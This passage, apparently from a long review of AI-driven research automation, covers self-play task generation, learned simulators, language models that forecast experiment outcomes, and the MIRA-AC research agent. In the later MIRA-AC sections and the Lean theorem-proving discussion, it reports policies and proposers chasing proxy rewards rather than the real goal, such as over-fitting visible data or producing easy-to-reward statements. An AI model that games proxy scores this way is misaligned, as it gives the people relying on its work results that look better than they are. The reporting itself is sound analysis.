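SSR starts with software that works. The proposer breaks part of it and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver sees the missing tests and must make the program pass them. Every bug can be fixed because the original code is a solution, much as the tensors made for AlphaTensor by adding up known pieces could all be solved. Before the solver sees a bug, automatic checks confirm that the bug makes tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it.

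SSR improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 10.4 points on one benchmark of real software problems and 7.8 on a harder one. It also worked better than training on the same software with human-written problem descriptions and tests. Humans still contributed a lot, because programmers had written all the software the model trained on. Wei and colleagues point out that a person who learned only from a Python interpreter, as Absolute Zero does, could master Python but would miss most of what real software contains.

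Other systems check answers differently. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions it writes with the help of an external search tool. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model invent optimisation problems and uses optimisation software to verify the answers.

It is hard to say which source of answers works best, because two teams compared these systems and each found that its own method came first. Liu and colleagues ran three of the systems on the same 4-billion-parameter model and reported averages of 44.9% for SPICE, 40.7% for Absolute Zero and 39.5% for R-Zero. In Huang and colleagues' tests, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on the same model.

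### Bad labels, narrow tasks and plateaus

R-Zero improved for three rounds and then got worse. Huang and colleagues checked its labels with Gemini, one of Google's models:

| Round | Mathematics score | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% |

A separate check with GPT-4o gave higher figures, but they also fell, from 79% to 69% and then 63% over the first three rounds, though neither check is perfect. Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the decline is a fundamental problem for systems that train themselves this way.

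The reward formula contributes to the problem. It gives the highest reward to questions that split the solver's answers evenly, which are also the questions where a majority vote is least reliable. A badly worded question can also split the answers and receive a high reward.

Wrong labels don't fully explain why performance declines. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when about half its labels were wrong, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when only 29% were wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its biases. When a single model did both jobs, it peaked after one round, and 67% of its labels were wrong by the third. This resembles KataGo's trouble with rings, since a copy with the same misconception is unlikely to expose it.

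Proposers also tend to produce a narrow range of tasks. When Wei and colleagues just asked for bugs, the model mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It wrote more useful bugs when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes from the software's history. R-Zero penalizes repetition, and removing that penalty lowered its mathematics score by 3.3 points.

A proposer can drift toward unhelpful problems even when a reliable checker verifies every solution. Bailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, over 80% of its statements eventually had the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These statements earned high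 rewards because they were hard and still provable, but they helped little with the problems the researchers wanted to solve.

The solver can cause a plateau too. With one common training method, Bailey and colleagues' solver became so predictable that it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on a given problem. The proposer then earned almost no rewards and stopped learning. Freezing the proposer didn't work well either, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer could write.

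### Choosing problems that help with other problems

Bailey and colleagues dealt with this by giving the proposer a purpose. They began with 3,323 theorems and asked it to write an easier, related problem for each one that the solver hadn't yet proved. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated each new problem was. The proposer's reward was

r = (1 − p) × guide score,

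with no reward for problems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30%.

The solver eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts at each. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, though it had about twice as many attempts.

Giving the proposer a target mattered more than the guide's scores. Without targets or the guide, training did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the proposer wrote many difficult, solvable problems. With targets but no guide, the solver would eventually have proved an estimated 65.5% of the theorems, compared with 67.1% for the full system. That 1.6-point gap is small given that the estimates are uncertain by about 1.1 points.

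The guide also depended on people exercising a modest form of research taste. Before the final run, Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the problems it produced and wrote instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

*CompassPlay* (2026) measures usefulness more directly. It calculates how training on a proposed task would change the solver's weights and compares this with the change from training on a reference task, which someone still has to choose. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

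### What this would take in research

A proposer for research could learn to suggest experiments whose results are uncertain but unimportant. Suppose it proposes a test of which of two training runs will score higher, when the runs differ only in their random starting numbers. The solver will predict correctly half the time, so R-Zero's formula would give the maximum reward if the true results were available. The reward would stay at the maximum because the solver can't learn to predict any better. Zhao and colleagues say that a proposer's reward should capture how much the solver is expected to improve, but they estimate this from the solver's success rate.

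The proposer would also need a way to check each answer. In one round, R-Zero writes 8,000 questions and collects ten answers to each. A laboratory can't attempt 8,000 projects ten times each to find out which ones are suitably difficult. It could do something similar with small computer experiments that finish in seconds, but then the proposer would learn which small experiments are difficult rather than which projects are. Checking answers against documents requires no experiments, but it works only for questions whose answers somebody already knows.

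People who expect open-ended task generation to be enough have a serious reply. Zhao and colleagues argue that a system that becomes more capable than people might learn little from tasks people write. In POET, walkers learned to cross some difficult courses by way of others that nobody would have picked as preparation, which suggests a further reason not to set goals in advance. Some research results also look useless for years and then turn out to matter. Bailey and colleagues add that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly, so a perfect checker may not be necessary.

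R-Zero supports the point about imperfect checking, at least in its early rounds. The case for leaving out goals is weaker, because Bailey and colleagues' proposer did not help with the target theorems when it had no targets. But they tested it with only one model and one kind of reward, and a proposer that also favored variety, as POET did, might have done better.

Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a guide that learns. They suggest rewarding the guide for proposed problems that quickly lead to a proof of the target theorem. Such a guide would be close to a value function for choosing problems, but it could learn only from targets the solver had already reached. A long run in Lean reaches hundreds of targets, while a laboratory may take years to reach one.

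## Learned simulators and small experiments in place of rollouts

AlphaGo's crude rollout policy could choose all the moves of a 200-move game in about 0.4 milliseconds. AI experiments take much longer. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected records of nine kinds of AI experiment, and a typical experiment took about 42 hours on an H100, a specialised Nvidia chip. The rollout policy could have played nearly 400 million games in that time. Experiments on the largest models can take weeks and use thousands of chips.

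A laboratory that lacks the resources to run every promising experiment has two main substitutes. It can predict the result with a learned simulator, or run a smaller version and hope the result holds at full size.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, had to learn the effects of moves. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built it from three functions and trained them together.

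- The representation function h turns what the program has observed so far, such as the board or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and gives the immediate reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

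To choose a move, MuZero applies h once to the real position. It then runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which g replaces the rules and f evaluates the imagined positions. The search uses only rewards, values and move probabilities, so the model doesn't have to predict anything else, and the hidden state doesn't need to hold enough information to reconstruct the board. Earlier learned models were often trained to predict the whole screen of a video game, including details that had no effect on the score.

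In training, the program takes a position from a stored game, applies g to the next five moves of that game, and compares its predictions with what happened. The loss is

L = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the starting position and the five imagined steps. In board games, the policy and value targets are the same as AlphaZero's.

MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero while using a smaller network to evaluate each position. It also beat the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

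A simulator for research could save effort in the same way. To choose between two experiments, a laboratory needs to know roughly how each will turn out and how valuable that result would be, but it doesn't need to predict every number in the logs. MuZero could do without written rules, but it still depended on an enormous number of real games that were quick to play and had clear results. For each board game, training used a million batches of 2,048 positions.

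A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learned more from old games by searching their positions again with the latest network. It used 200 million frames per Atari game, a hundredth of what the main version used, and reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's. The best earlier program with that much experience reached 431%. A laboratory could similarly reassess its old records with a better model, although this wouldn't produce new experimental results.

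### How errors grow in imagined continuations

Each imagined step starts from the output of the one before, so errors carry over. Suppose every step adds an error of 1% and multiplies the existing error by m. After k steps, the total is

1% × (1 + m + m² + … + mᵏ⁻¹).

| Effect of each step on existing errors | After 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by a fifth (m = 0.8) | 3.4% | 4.9% |
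| Leaves them unchanged (m = 1) | 5% | 20% |
| Enlarges them by a fifth (m = 1.2) | 7.4% | 187% |

A learned simulator can be almost as reliable over many steps as over a few if its early errors shrink as the steps continue, but if they grow, it may be useful for five steps and worthless for twenty. Research probably has errors of both kinds. A small error about how well an experiment will go may not matter, but if it changes which experiment the simulator predicts next, the later predictions will be about a different project.

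MuZero reduces the build-up of model errors by training on five-step continuations and penalising the errors that accumulate over them. Its value function also lets the search use short continuations. In Go, MuZero matched a program that was given the exact rules, even when both searched for up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned model may have been less accurate there. These tests varied the amount of search rather than the length of the continuations, so they don't show how quickly MuZero's errors grow.

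Another remedy is to keep imagined continuations short and start each one from real data, as an earlier method called MBPO does. In research, this would mean predicting one or two experiments ahead, running the most promising one and predicting again from its actual result.

MuZero's dynamics function also gives a single outcome for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random outcomes for later work, but a research simulator would need to model them, because even training runs that differ only in their random seed give different scores.

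### Small runs in place of large ones

A small experiment gives a real measurement, but on a model of the wrong size. To estimate what would happen at full size, researchers often fit a scaling law such as

L(N) = E + A/N^α,

where L is the model's error in predicting text (its loss), N is its number of parameters, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. They estimate E, A and α from small runs and extend the curve to larger ones.

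The curves for two methods can cross. In this invented example, the losses for datasets A and B are 2 + x and 1.8 + 1.3x, where x = (N/100 million)^−0.3.

| Parameters | Loss with dataset A | Loss with dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 | 4.39 |
| 100 million | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| 10 billion | 2.25 | 2.13 |

The ranking reverses at about 390 million parameters. A laboratory that compared the datasets only at 100 million would choose A, which is wrong for a large model. If it also compared them at 10 million, it would see B's disadvantage shrink from 0.40 to 0.10 and might expect it to disappear. With real data, the gaps are often so small that random variation hides the trend.

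*DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested how accurately the small models predicted which datasets would do better at the largest size. Across the 10 tasks used for evaluation, accuracy depended heavily on the task. MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, took much less computation to predict than HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. SocialIQA, a test about social situations, was difficult to predict from small models of any size. A dataset that did better on SocialIQA in a small run therefore might not do better even at 1 billion parameters, and the largest language models are far bigger than that.

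Training settings raise the same difficulty. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the network. Trying 20 rates on a small model takes little compute, but the best rate usually changes as the network gets wider. Researchers can largely correct for this by adjusting the initial weights and update sizes according to each layer's width, so that the best rate for a small model also suits a large one. This works because they have a theory of how the best rate depends on width, but most new research ideas don't come with a comparable theory.

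Results can also reverse between models of about the same size. Wang and colleagues tested many changes on five small language models with different training recipes. One change involved Muon, a method for updating a network's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped the other models, so a simple predictor that copied the results of the most similar past experiments forecast that this one would reduce the text-prediction error of Nanochat, one of the five, by 0.018 bits per byte. The change increased the error by 0.036 instead. Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, so there was less for the change to improve. A pilot therefore has to resemble the full experiment in its starting recipe as well as in its size.

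### Language models that rank experiments

That simple predictor failed because it didn't take Nanochat's recipe into account. A language model can read the recipe. Without any past results, Claude Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035, which was almost exactly right.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two ideas from the same paper had done better on most of that paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older ideas and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the search tool.

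The 52% score may reflect some ability. Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. But fine-tuning on actual results clearly helped, while training the model on its own written reasoning didn't.

Most papers report that their new method wins, so the model might have just learned to pick the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also didn't bias the model toward them.

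They then compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. The majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, and the system 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, which is weak evidence that the system is generally better. On unpublished ideas that researchers had tested for another study, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. That is probably a better guide to its usefulness than the 77%, because a laboratory chooses among ideas that haven't been through peer review.

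Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict a gain instead of choosing between two ideas, and they gave it past experiments to read instead of fine-tuning it. They measured how well it ranked new experiments by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With past results from the same kind of experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77, and Claude outperformed two standard statistical methods given the same records. When the past results came only from other language models' training recipes, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, although the improvement could have been chance for two of the five recipes.

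Past results helped more than extra thinking. On one recipe, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving Claude past results at the lowest setting improved the correlation to 0.89. Of 13 language models, the worst one with past results did better than the best one without them. This supports the idea that research judgment comes from seeing the results of many experiments, at least for small changes to a known recipe.

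Wang and colleagues also tested whether better rankings led to better choices. On the same recipe, they used each method to pick three of 16 candidates, then measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. The average shortfall was 0.0132 bits per byte for random picks, 0.0028 for Claude without records and 0.0007 with them. But repeating an identical training run with different random numbers changed the score by about 0.005, so much of the remaining difference between the top candidates may have been luck. Claude clearly chose better than chance, but it is harder to say how much the records helped it find the best candidate.

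### Predicting the size of an effect

A predictor can rank experiments perfectly and still be wrong about the size of their effects. If it forecasts gains of 1% and 2% for two changes that actually bring 10% and 20%, a laboratory that can test only one will still choose the better one, but a laboratory deciding whether either is worth testing may reject both.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities. Three language models proposed changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, half of them meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Five models then read the code and predicted the new scores. For the 269 changes with usable results, the best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and the worst, Kimi K3, did so 69% of the time. R², the share of variance that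 predictions and results have in common, was 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3.

Even the best predictor made large mistakes. In a task about identifying dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of about 1.3 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.0.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. This is true if one starts from the results, but a laboratory has to start from the prediction. The slope of the best-fitting line for results given predictions is

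R² / (slope for predictions given results) = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80.

When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the average result is about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 for Kimi K3. A laboratory should therefore scale these predictions down.

### Calibration and the choice of experiment

Forecasts are well calibrated if experiments succeed as often as predicted, so that, for example, 30% of those given a 30% chance succeed. A forecaster who gives every experiment the average success rate can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which experiments are more likely to succeed.

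Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six language models read seven recent papers and propose 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for passing and estimated the probability that the result would meet it. Other models then ran the experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones. Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments passed. On average, four of the six models were overconfident and two were underconfident.

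The models had read the papers' code and searched the literature before making their proposals, but this didn't measurably improve their forecasts. A new copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the experimental plans did about as well.

The models were less successful at choosing which experiment to run. In 38% of cases, their top choice out of five was the one that a panel of three language models rated most valuable, compared with 20% for random picks. However, Kanke found no evidence that this was better than always choosing the experiment the model had written first. The panel's ratings could also be wrong, since no human researchers checked them.

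Part of the difficulty is that an experiment that passes its threshold isn't necessarily worth running. The models' first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, so the models tended to favour experiments that were likely to pass. Whether an experiment passes can also depend on where the threshold is set. Four agents tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it, but the three agents that had required a difference of 5 percentage points passed and the one that had required 8 failed. A value function trained on these pass-or-fail results would partly learn how cautiously each model sets its thresholds.

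### JANUS and the value of looking ahead

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, put a predictor inside a system that does research. One language model proposes experiments, and a second, which they call the world model, compares the proposals in pairs before the system runs any of them. It judges how much each one would improve the current best result, how much it would help decide what to do next, and what promising follow-ups it would make possible. The system combines these into a single score,

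(improvement + β × information + γ × follow-ups) / (1 + β + γ),

and changes β and γ according to recent progress and the remaining budget. An experiment can therefore rank first even if it is unlikely to improve the result itself.

On 30 machine-learning research tasks, JANUS beat every human-designed baseline on 17, while OpenAI's Codex agent with the same language model did so on 16. With a weaker language model, JANUS did so on 13 and Codex on 11. JANUS also did better than Codex on three longer projects, usually after fewer experiments.

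When Liu and colleagues removed both the world model and the system that learned lessons from past experiments, results got worse on all three projects. Because they removed the two together, the test doesn't show how much the world model's ranking of proposals helped. In a cleaner comparison, they kept the world model but made it consider only immediate improvement, and results were again worse on all three projects. This suggests that the criterion used to rank proposals matters, but it doesn't show how accurate the world model's forecasts are, which Liu and colleagues did not report.

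### When a prediction is worth its cost

Suppose a laboratory has 16 possible changes to a model and will adopt one. Wang and colleagues estimate that predicting all 16 results costs about $6.30 and that a typical experiment costs about $127. Suppose a pilot costs a tenth of that, or $12.70.

If gains and predictions are normally distributed, the best of 16 changes is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. The change with the highest prediction is on average 1.77ρ standard deviations better, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and true gains. A predictor with correlation ρ picks the better of two random candidates with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 75% to about 0.70. Opus 5.5 also had a correlation of about 0.70 in the tests by Bansal and colleagues. For simplicity, the table assumes that full runs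 measure gains exactly.

| Method | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run one at random | 0 | $127 |
| Run two at random and keep the better | 0.56 | $254 |
| Run five at random and keep the best | 1.16 | $635 |
| Predict all 16 with 60% accuracy, run the top one | 0.55 | $133 |
| Predict all 16 with 75% accuracy, run the top one | 1.24 | $133 |
| Pilot all 16 with 86% accuracy, run the top one | 1.59 | $330 |
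| Run all 16 | 1.77 | $2,032 |

A predictor with 60% accuracy is thus worth about as much as a second full run, at a twentieth of the price. Even 51% accuracy would add about 0.06 standard deviations for $6.30, more per dollar than running a second random candidate. A predictor used only to decide what to run first can therefore be worth its cost even if it is quite inaccurate.

In the table, running the pilots instead of using the better predictor costs $197 more and adds 0.35 standard deviations, so a laboratory should run them if the gain is worth more than the extra cost. It could also use predictions to choose four or five candidates for pilots, which would cost less than testing all 16.

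These prices exclude the cost of the past experiments that make the predictions accurate. Wang and colleagues supplied 320 earlier results for the recipe on which Claude's correlation reached 0.89. Producing those results would cost about $17,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Using these predictions makes sense if the laboratory already has the results or will use them for many decisions, but not for a single choice among 16 changes.

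The evidence also comes from fairly small experiments. Runs in Bansal and colleagues' study lasted at most 15 minutes, and those in Wang and colleagues' records averaged 65 chip-hours. If one run costs millions of dollars, the price of a prediction hardly matters, but the laboratory will have few finished runs of that size to check the predictor against.

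## Value functions trained on research itself

JANUS and similar systems mostly predict the results of individual experiments. A value function for research has to forecast how much more a project will achieve from its current state, including through experiments that nobody has proposed yet. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, October 2026), a paper by researchers from Meta and two universities, describes a system that learns to make such forecasts from finished projects and uses them to train the policy that chooses what to investigate. The basic system is called MIRA, and the trained version is called MIRA-AC (for actor-critic).

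### One investigation as one move

MIRA divides research between two language-model agents. The outer agent reads a selection of the project's findings, then either ends the project or writes a work order with an objective, an approach and success criteria. The other agent, the executor, carries out the order. It may write code, run several experiments and fix its mistakes before saving its results and a handover note in a shared repository. Both agents then start again with empty contexts, so only the repository carries over.

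Training treats each investigation as a single move, however long it takes, and a project has at most 20 moves. This avoids the difficulty DeepSeek had in deciding what counts as one step of free text. Policy training adjusted only the outer agent's decisions, which made up about a quarter of the tokens that the two agents wrote.

The arrangement helped even without training. On 30 advanced olympiad proof problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 67.1% by itself and 100% inside MIRA. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers made the model keep working until it had written as many tokens as MIRA, so much of the gain came from persistence. In a 48-hour attempt to improve an unusual language-model architecture, MIRA reached a loss of 3.05 and OpenAI's Codex agent, using the same model, reached 3.23, but each system made only one attempt.

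### What the critic forecasts

Each environment scores the current solution on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for an investigation is the amount by which it raises the best score so far, so a failed experiment earns 0. The value of a project's state is the expected sum of its future rewards. If the best score is now 0.6 and the project will finish at 0.75 on average, the value is 0.15.

The critic forecasts the improvement to expect if the current policy carries on, which can be much less than the best improvement possible. A low forecast may mean that the project has little room left to improve, or that the policy wouldn't find the improvements that remain. The critic also evaluates only the state of the project and doesn't compare possible work orders.

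The critic is a language model that forecasts how much further a project will improve by answering a multiple-choice question. The letters A to K stand for improvements of 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0, and the forecast is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each letter. If a project went on to improve by 0.23, training pushes the model towards giving 70% probability to 0.2 and 30% to 0.3.

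Samanta and colleagues trained critics on 50 projects from an environment and tested them on 50 projects with different tasks. Forecasting once per decision gave a root mean squared error 0.110 lower than forecasting at every token of the decision. Some of this forecasting is easy because the critic's inputs include the best score so far and the number of decisions left, which both limit how much a project can still improve. A fairly accurate critic might therefore be poor at identifying promising directions.

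Experience from other fields also helped. A critic trained on the other three environments and then on five projects from the new one had an error 0.053 lower than a critic trained only on those five projects. This is encouraging for laboratories, which have few finished projects of any one kind.

### Credit for a failed experiment

Suppose a project's best score after each of four investigations is 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The second investigation ruled out a hypothesis but didn't improve the solution. Before it began, the critic had forecast a further improvement of 0.2, and the actual improvement was 0.5. One way to assign credit is to take the difference:

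credit = actual further improvement − forecast = 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.

Another way to assign credit, used in training OpenAI Five, is to compare the forecasts before and after a step. If ruling out the hypothesis earned no immediate reward but raised the forecast from 0.2 to 0.4, the credit is 0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2.

MIRA-AC blends the critic's intermediate predictions with the actual result using a setting λ, where λ = 1 uses only the actual result. For a project of 20 decisions, λ is 0.9975, so the credit is close to +0.3. In DeepSeek's tests, PPO also worked best when it relied least on the critic's intermediate predictions.

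The drawback of this choice is that the second investigation would still have received about +0.3 if it had been a waste of time and the fourth had succeeded anyway. Training can correct this only by averaging over many projects. Comparing forecasts would separate a useful failure from a useless one immediately, but only with an accurate critic. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) raises the same difficulty, arguing that a negative result may save months of work but that nobody can reliably judge its value from the final answer without a record of how the research changed.

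In MIRA-AC, one network acts as both critic and policy. Learning to forecast progress therefore also changes how the network chooses investigations.

### The results

The team used four environments. In symbolic regression, the agent looks for an equation that fits a dataset. In physics discovery, it runs simulated experiments to find an invented law of motion. In causal discovery, it works out which variables affect which. Each of these has 100 tasks. In the fourth environment, the agent improves the design of a small neural network, and each of its 50 tasks is attempted twice. The table shows the number of tasks solved in the first three environments and, for the fourth, the number of wins in 100 comparisons with untrained MIRA. All the agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model.

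| Training | Feedback | Equations | Physics | Network designs | Causal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 | 8 | – | 76 |
| Separate critic, forecast at every token | Final success | 55 | 9 | 49 | 79 |
| Separate critic, one forecast per decision | Final success | 58 | 9 | 43 | 82 |
| MIRA-AC | Final success | 65 | 6 | 49 | 56 |
| Separate critic, forecast at every token | Proxy | 55 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
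| Separate critic, one forecast per decision, as a plain number | Proxy | 50 | 6 | 46 | 84 |
| Separate critic, one forecast per decision, by letters | Proxy | 59 | 8 | 53 | 76 |
| MIRA-AC | Proxy | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |
| MIRA-AC, trained on all but causal graphs | Proxy | 63 | 10 | 55 | 84 |

Samanta and colleagues give these counts without error bars and trained only one policy per row. If the results on different tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between two rows is roughly 7 tasks for equations, 4 for physics and 7 for causal graphs. The rise from 50 to 60 equations could therefore be luck, and the rise from 8 to 10 in physics could easily be. A policy no better than the untrained one would win at least 58 of 100 comparisons about 7% of the time. The clearest effect of MIRA-AC's training within a single environment is the fall from 76 to 48 causal graphs, which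 is more than four standard errors. Comparing the rows task by task might give more precise estimates, but it wouldn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

The proxy probably didn't cause that fall. MIRA-AC also did badly on causal graphs when trained on final success, solving 56, while policies with a separate critic of the same type solved 76 and 82. This suggests a problem in the combined design, such as critic training interfering with the policy in the network they share. The graphs were also mostly right. A task counts as solved only if every arrow is correct, but measured by the number of wrong arrows, MIRA-AC closed 91% of the distance between an empty graph and the true one, compared with 97% for the untrained system.

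The policy in the last row solved 84 causal graphs without any policy training on them. It generalized less than this suggests, because its network had first trained as a critic on all four environments, including causal discovery. A better test, according to the paper, would exclude an environment from both kinds of training. Still, this is the only MIRA-AC policy in the table that scored at least as well as untrained MIRA in every environment, and it trained on the widest range of tasks.

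### What a hundred short tasks can show

The final test in the equation, physics and causal environments used the same 100 tasks as training, although each project started afresh. The scores therefore don't show that the policy would do better on a new equation or physical law. The investigations were also short. In the network-design tasks, for example, each candidate trained on a single processor thread. Samanta and colleagues haven't tried investigations that last hours or days, during which the policy and critic could change many times before a result arrived.

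The experiment does suggest that a few hundred projects are enough to change how a language model does research. This is far fewer than the 200,000 suggested by the comparison with AlphaZero. GPT-5.5 compared 400 pairs of projects by the untrained policy and the trained policy in the last row of the table. It found that 28% of the trained policy's projects included a test that distinguished between competing ideas, compared with 17% of the untrained policy's. It also found that 19% of the trained policy's projects kept trying small variations of an unproductive idea, compared with 34% of the untrained policy's.

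These figures depend on the judgments of one model, GPT-5.5. On the network-design tasks, when it wasn't shown the final scores, it rated the untrained policy's research as better in 53 of 100 pairs, even though the trained policy won 55 of them. Either the trained policy succeeded through research that looked worse, or GPT-5.5 isn't a good judge of research.

### When the proxy and the final test disagree

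During a project, the agent sees only proxy scores. A separate final evaluation follows after it submits its solution. For equations, the proxy is the error on data the agent can see, and the final test uses hidden data. For physics, the proxy is how well the proposed law fits the experiments already run, and in the final test the law is tried on new trajectories and GPT-5.5 grades the explanation. For network designs, the final test repeats the training under harder conditions.

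Causal discovery is the exception because its proxy measures the distance to the true graph, as does the final evaluation. After an experiment, a scientist is never told how far the current theory is from the truth.

In the other environments, a higher proxy score sometimes led to a worse result. In one chemistry task, the trained policy chose an equation that reduced the error on visible data more than a thousandfold. Its own work order already included a warning that the equation depended on a constant taken from the edge of the data and might fail elsewhere. The equation scored 0 in the final evaluation, while the untrained policy's simpler equation scored almost 1.

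In a physics task, the trained policy found an inverse-square law early, then used its remaining experiments trying to improve a visible score, and finished with 0.00085. The untrained policy checked how the force changed with distance and direction, and got a perfect score. In another task, the trained policy won by changing one particle's property in isolation, which identified the correct law from two candidates.

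Training on proxy scores may encourage a policy to keep improving those scores after it has answered the scientific question, though single cases can't prove that it does. Training on final success avoids this incentive, and the policies trained this way solved the most equations (65), but they did no better than even on network designs. Final success also gives only one result per project, and in physics the untrained policy succeeded in only 8 of 100 projects.

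### Pilot experiments as the slow expert

MIRA-AC reinforces decisions that turned out well. Expert iteration also needs a slow procedure that makes better choices than the policy, so that the policy can be trained on those choices. In Go this procedure is tree search, and in research it might be a set of pilot experiments.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 15 possible next programs at each step. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner in full. One version of this judge read the code, the plans and the scores of earlier programs. The other version first spent five minutes running cut-down experiments, for example with less data or shorter training. The team tested both versions on 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task.

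| How the agent chose among the 15 programs | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading them | 0.711 |
| After pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |

A score of 1 equals the best published result. The last method is a benchmark rather than a practical option, because the team didn't count the time for the 14 losing programs. Pilots gained about 70% of what this benchmark gained over random choice, even though they took up some of the 24 hours. Both judges reached the random method's final score after about 15 hours. But the advantage was modest. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either judge beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

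Foster and colleagues also measured how often the judges picked the better of two programs in 1,000 pairs from earlier projects. Three leading models were right 65–67% of the time from reading alone. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes of pilots, 82.8% with 30 minutes, and 84.0% with four hours. More search therefore gave better labels, but a 48-fold increase, from five minutes to four hours, added only 5.5 percentage points.

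The judges in this study are frozen, so they don't learn from the pilots. Full expert iteration would also train the reading judge to predict which program will do best in the pilots, use the improved judge to choose what to pilot, and repeat. One advantage, which Jang sees in AlphaGo's training, is that the learner never has to start with a success rate of zero. Even if all 15 programs are poor, one is usually the least bad, and the judge can learn from that.

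A pilot differs from search in Go because it brings in new facts, such as whether a dataset is noisy or a training method is unstable. Search only calculates the best move, which the position and the rules already determine. A judge can learn to predict the results of pilots only if similar facts recur across projects. It may have to run a pilot for every truly new idea, however many earlier pilots it has learned from.

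The labels also depend on how the original agent searched. Foster and colleagues wanted to reward ideas with long-term potential, so they call a program better if it, or any program later developed from it, reached the higher score. But the agent always developed the program with the best score so far, so ideas that started slowly had few chances to improve. A judge trained on these labels would learn to undervalue such ideas. An exploration bonus like AlphaGo's would reduce this problem, but the agent would have to run more experiments that look unpromising.

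### Rewarding ideas by running them

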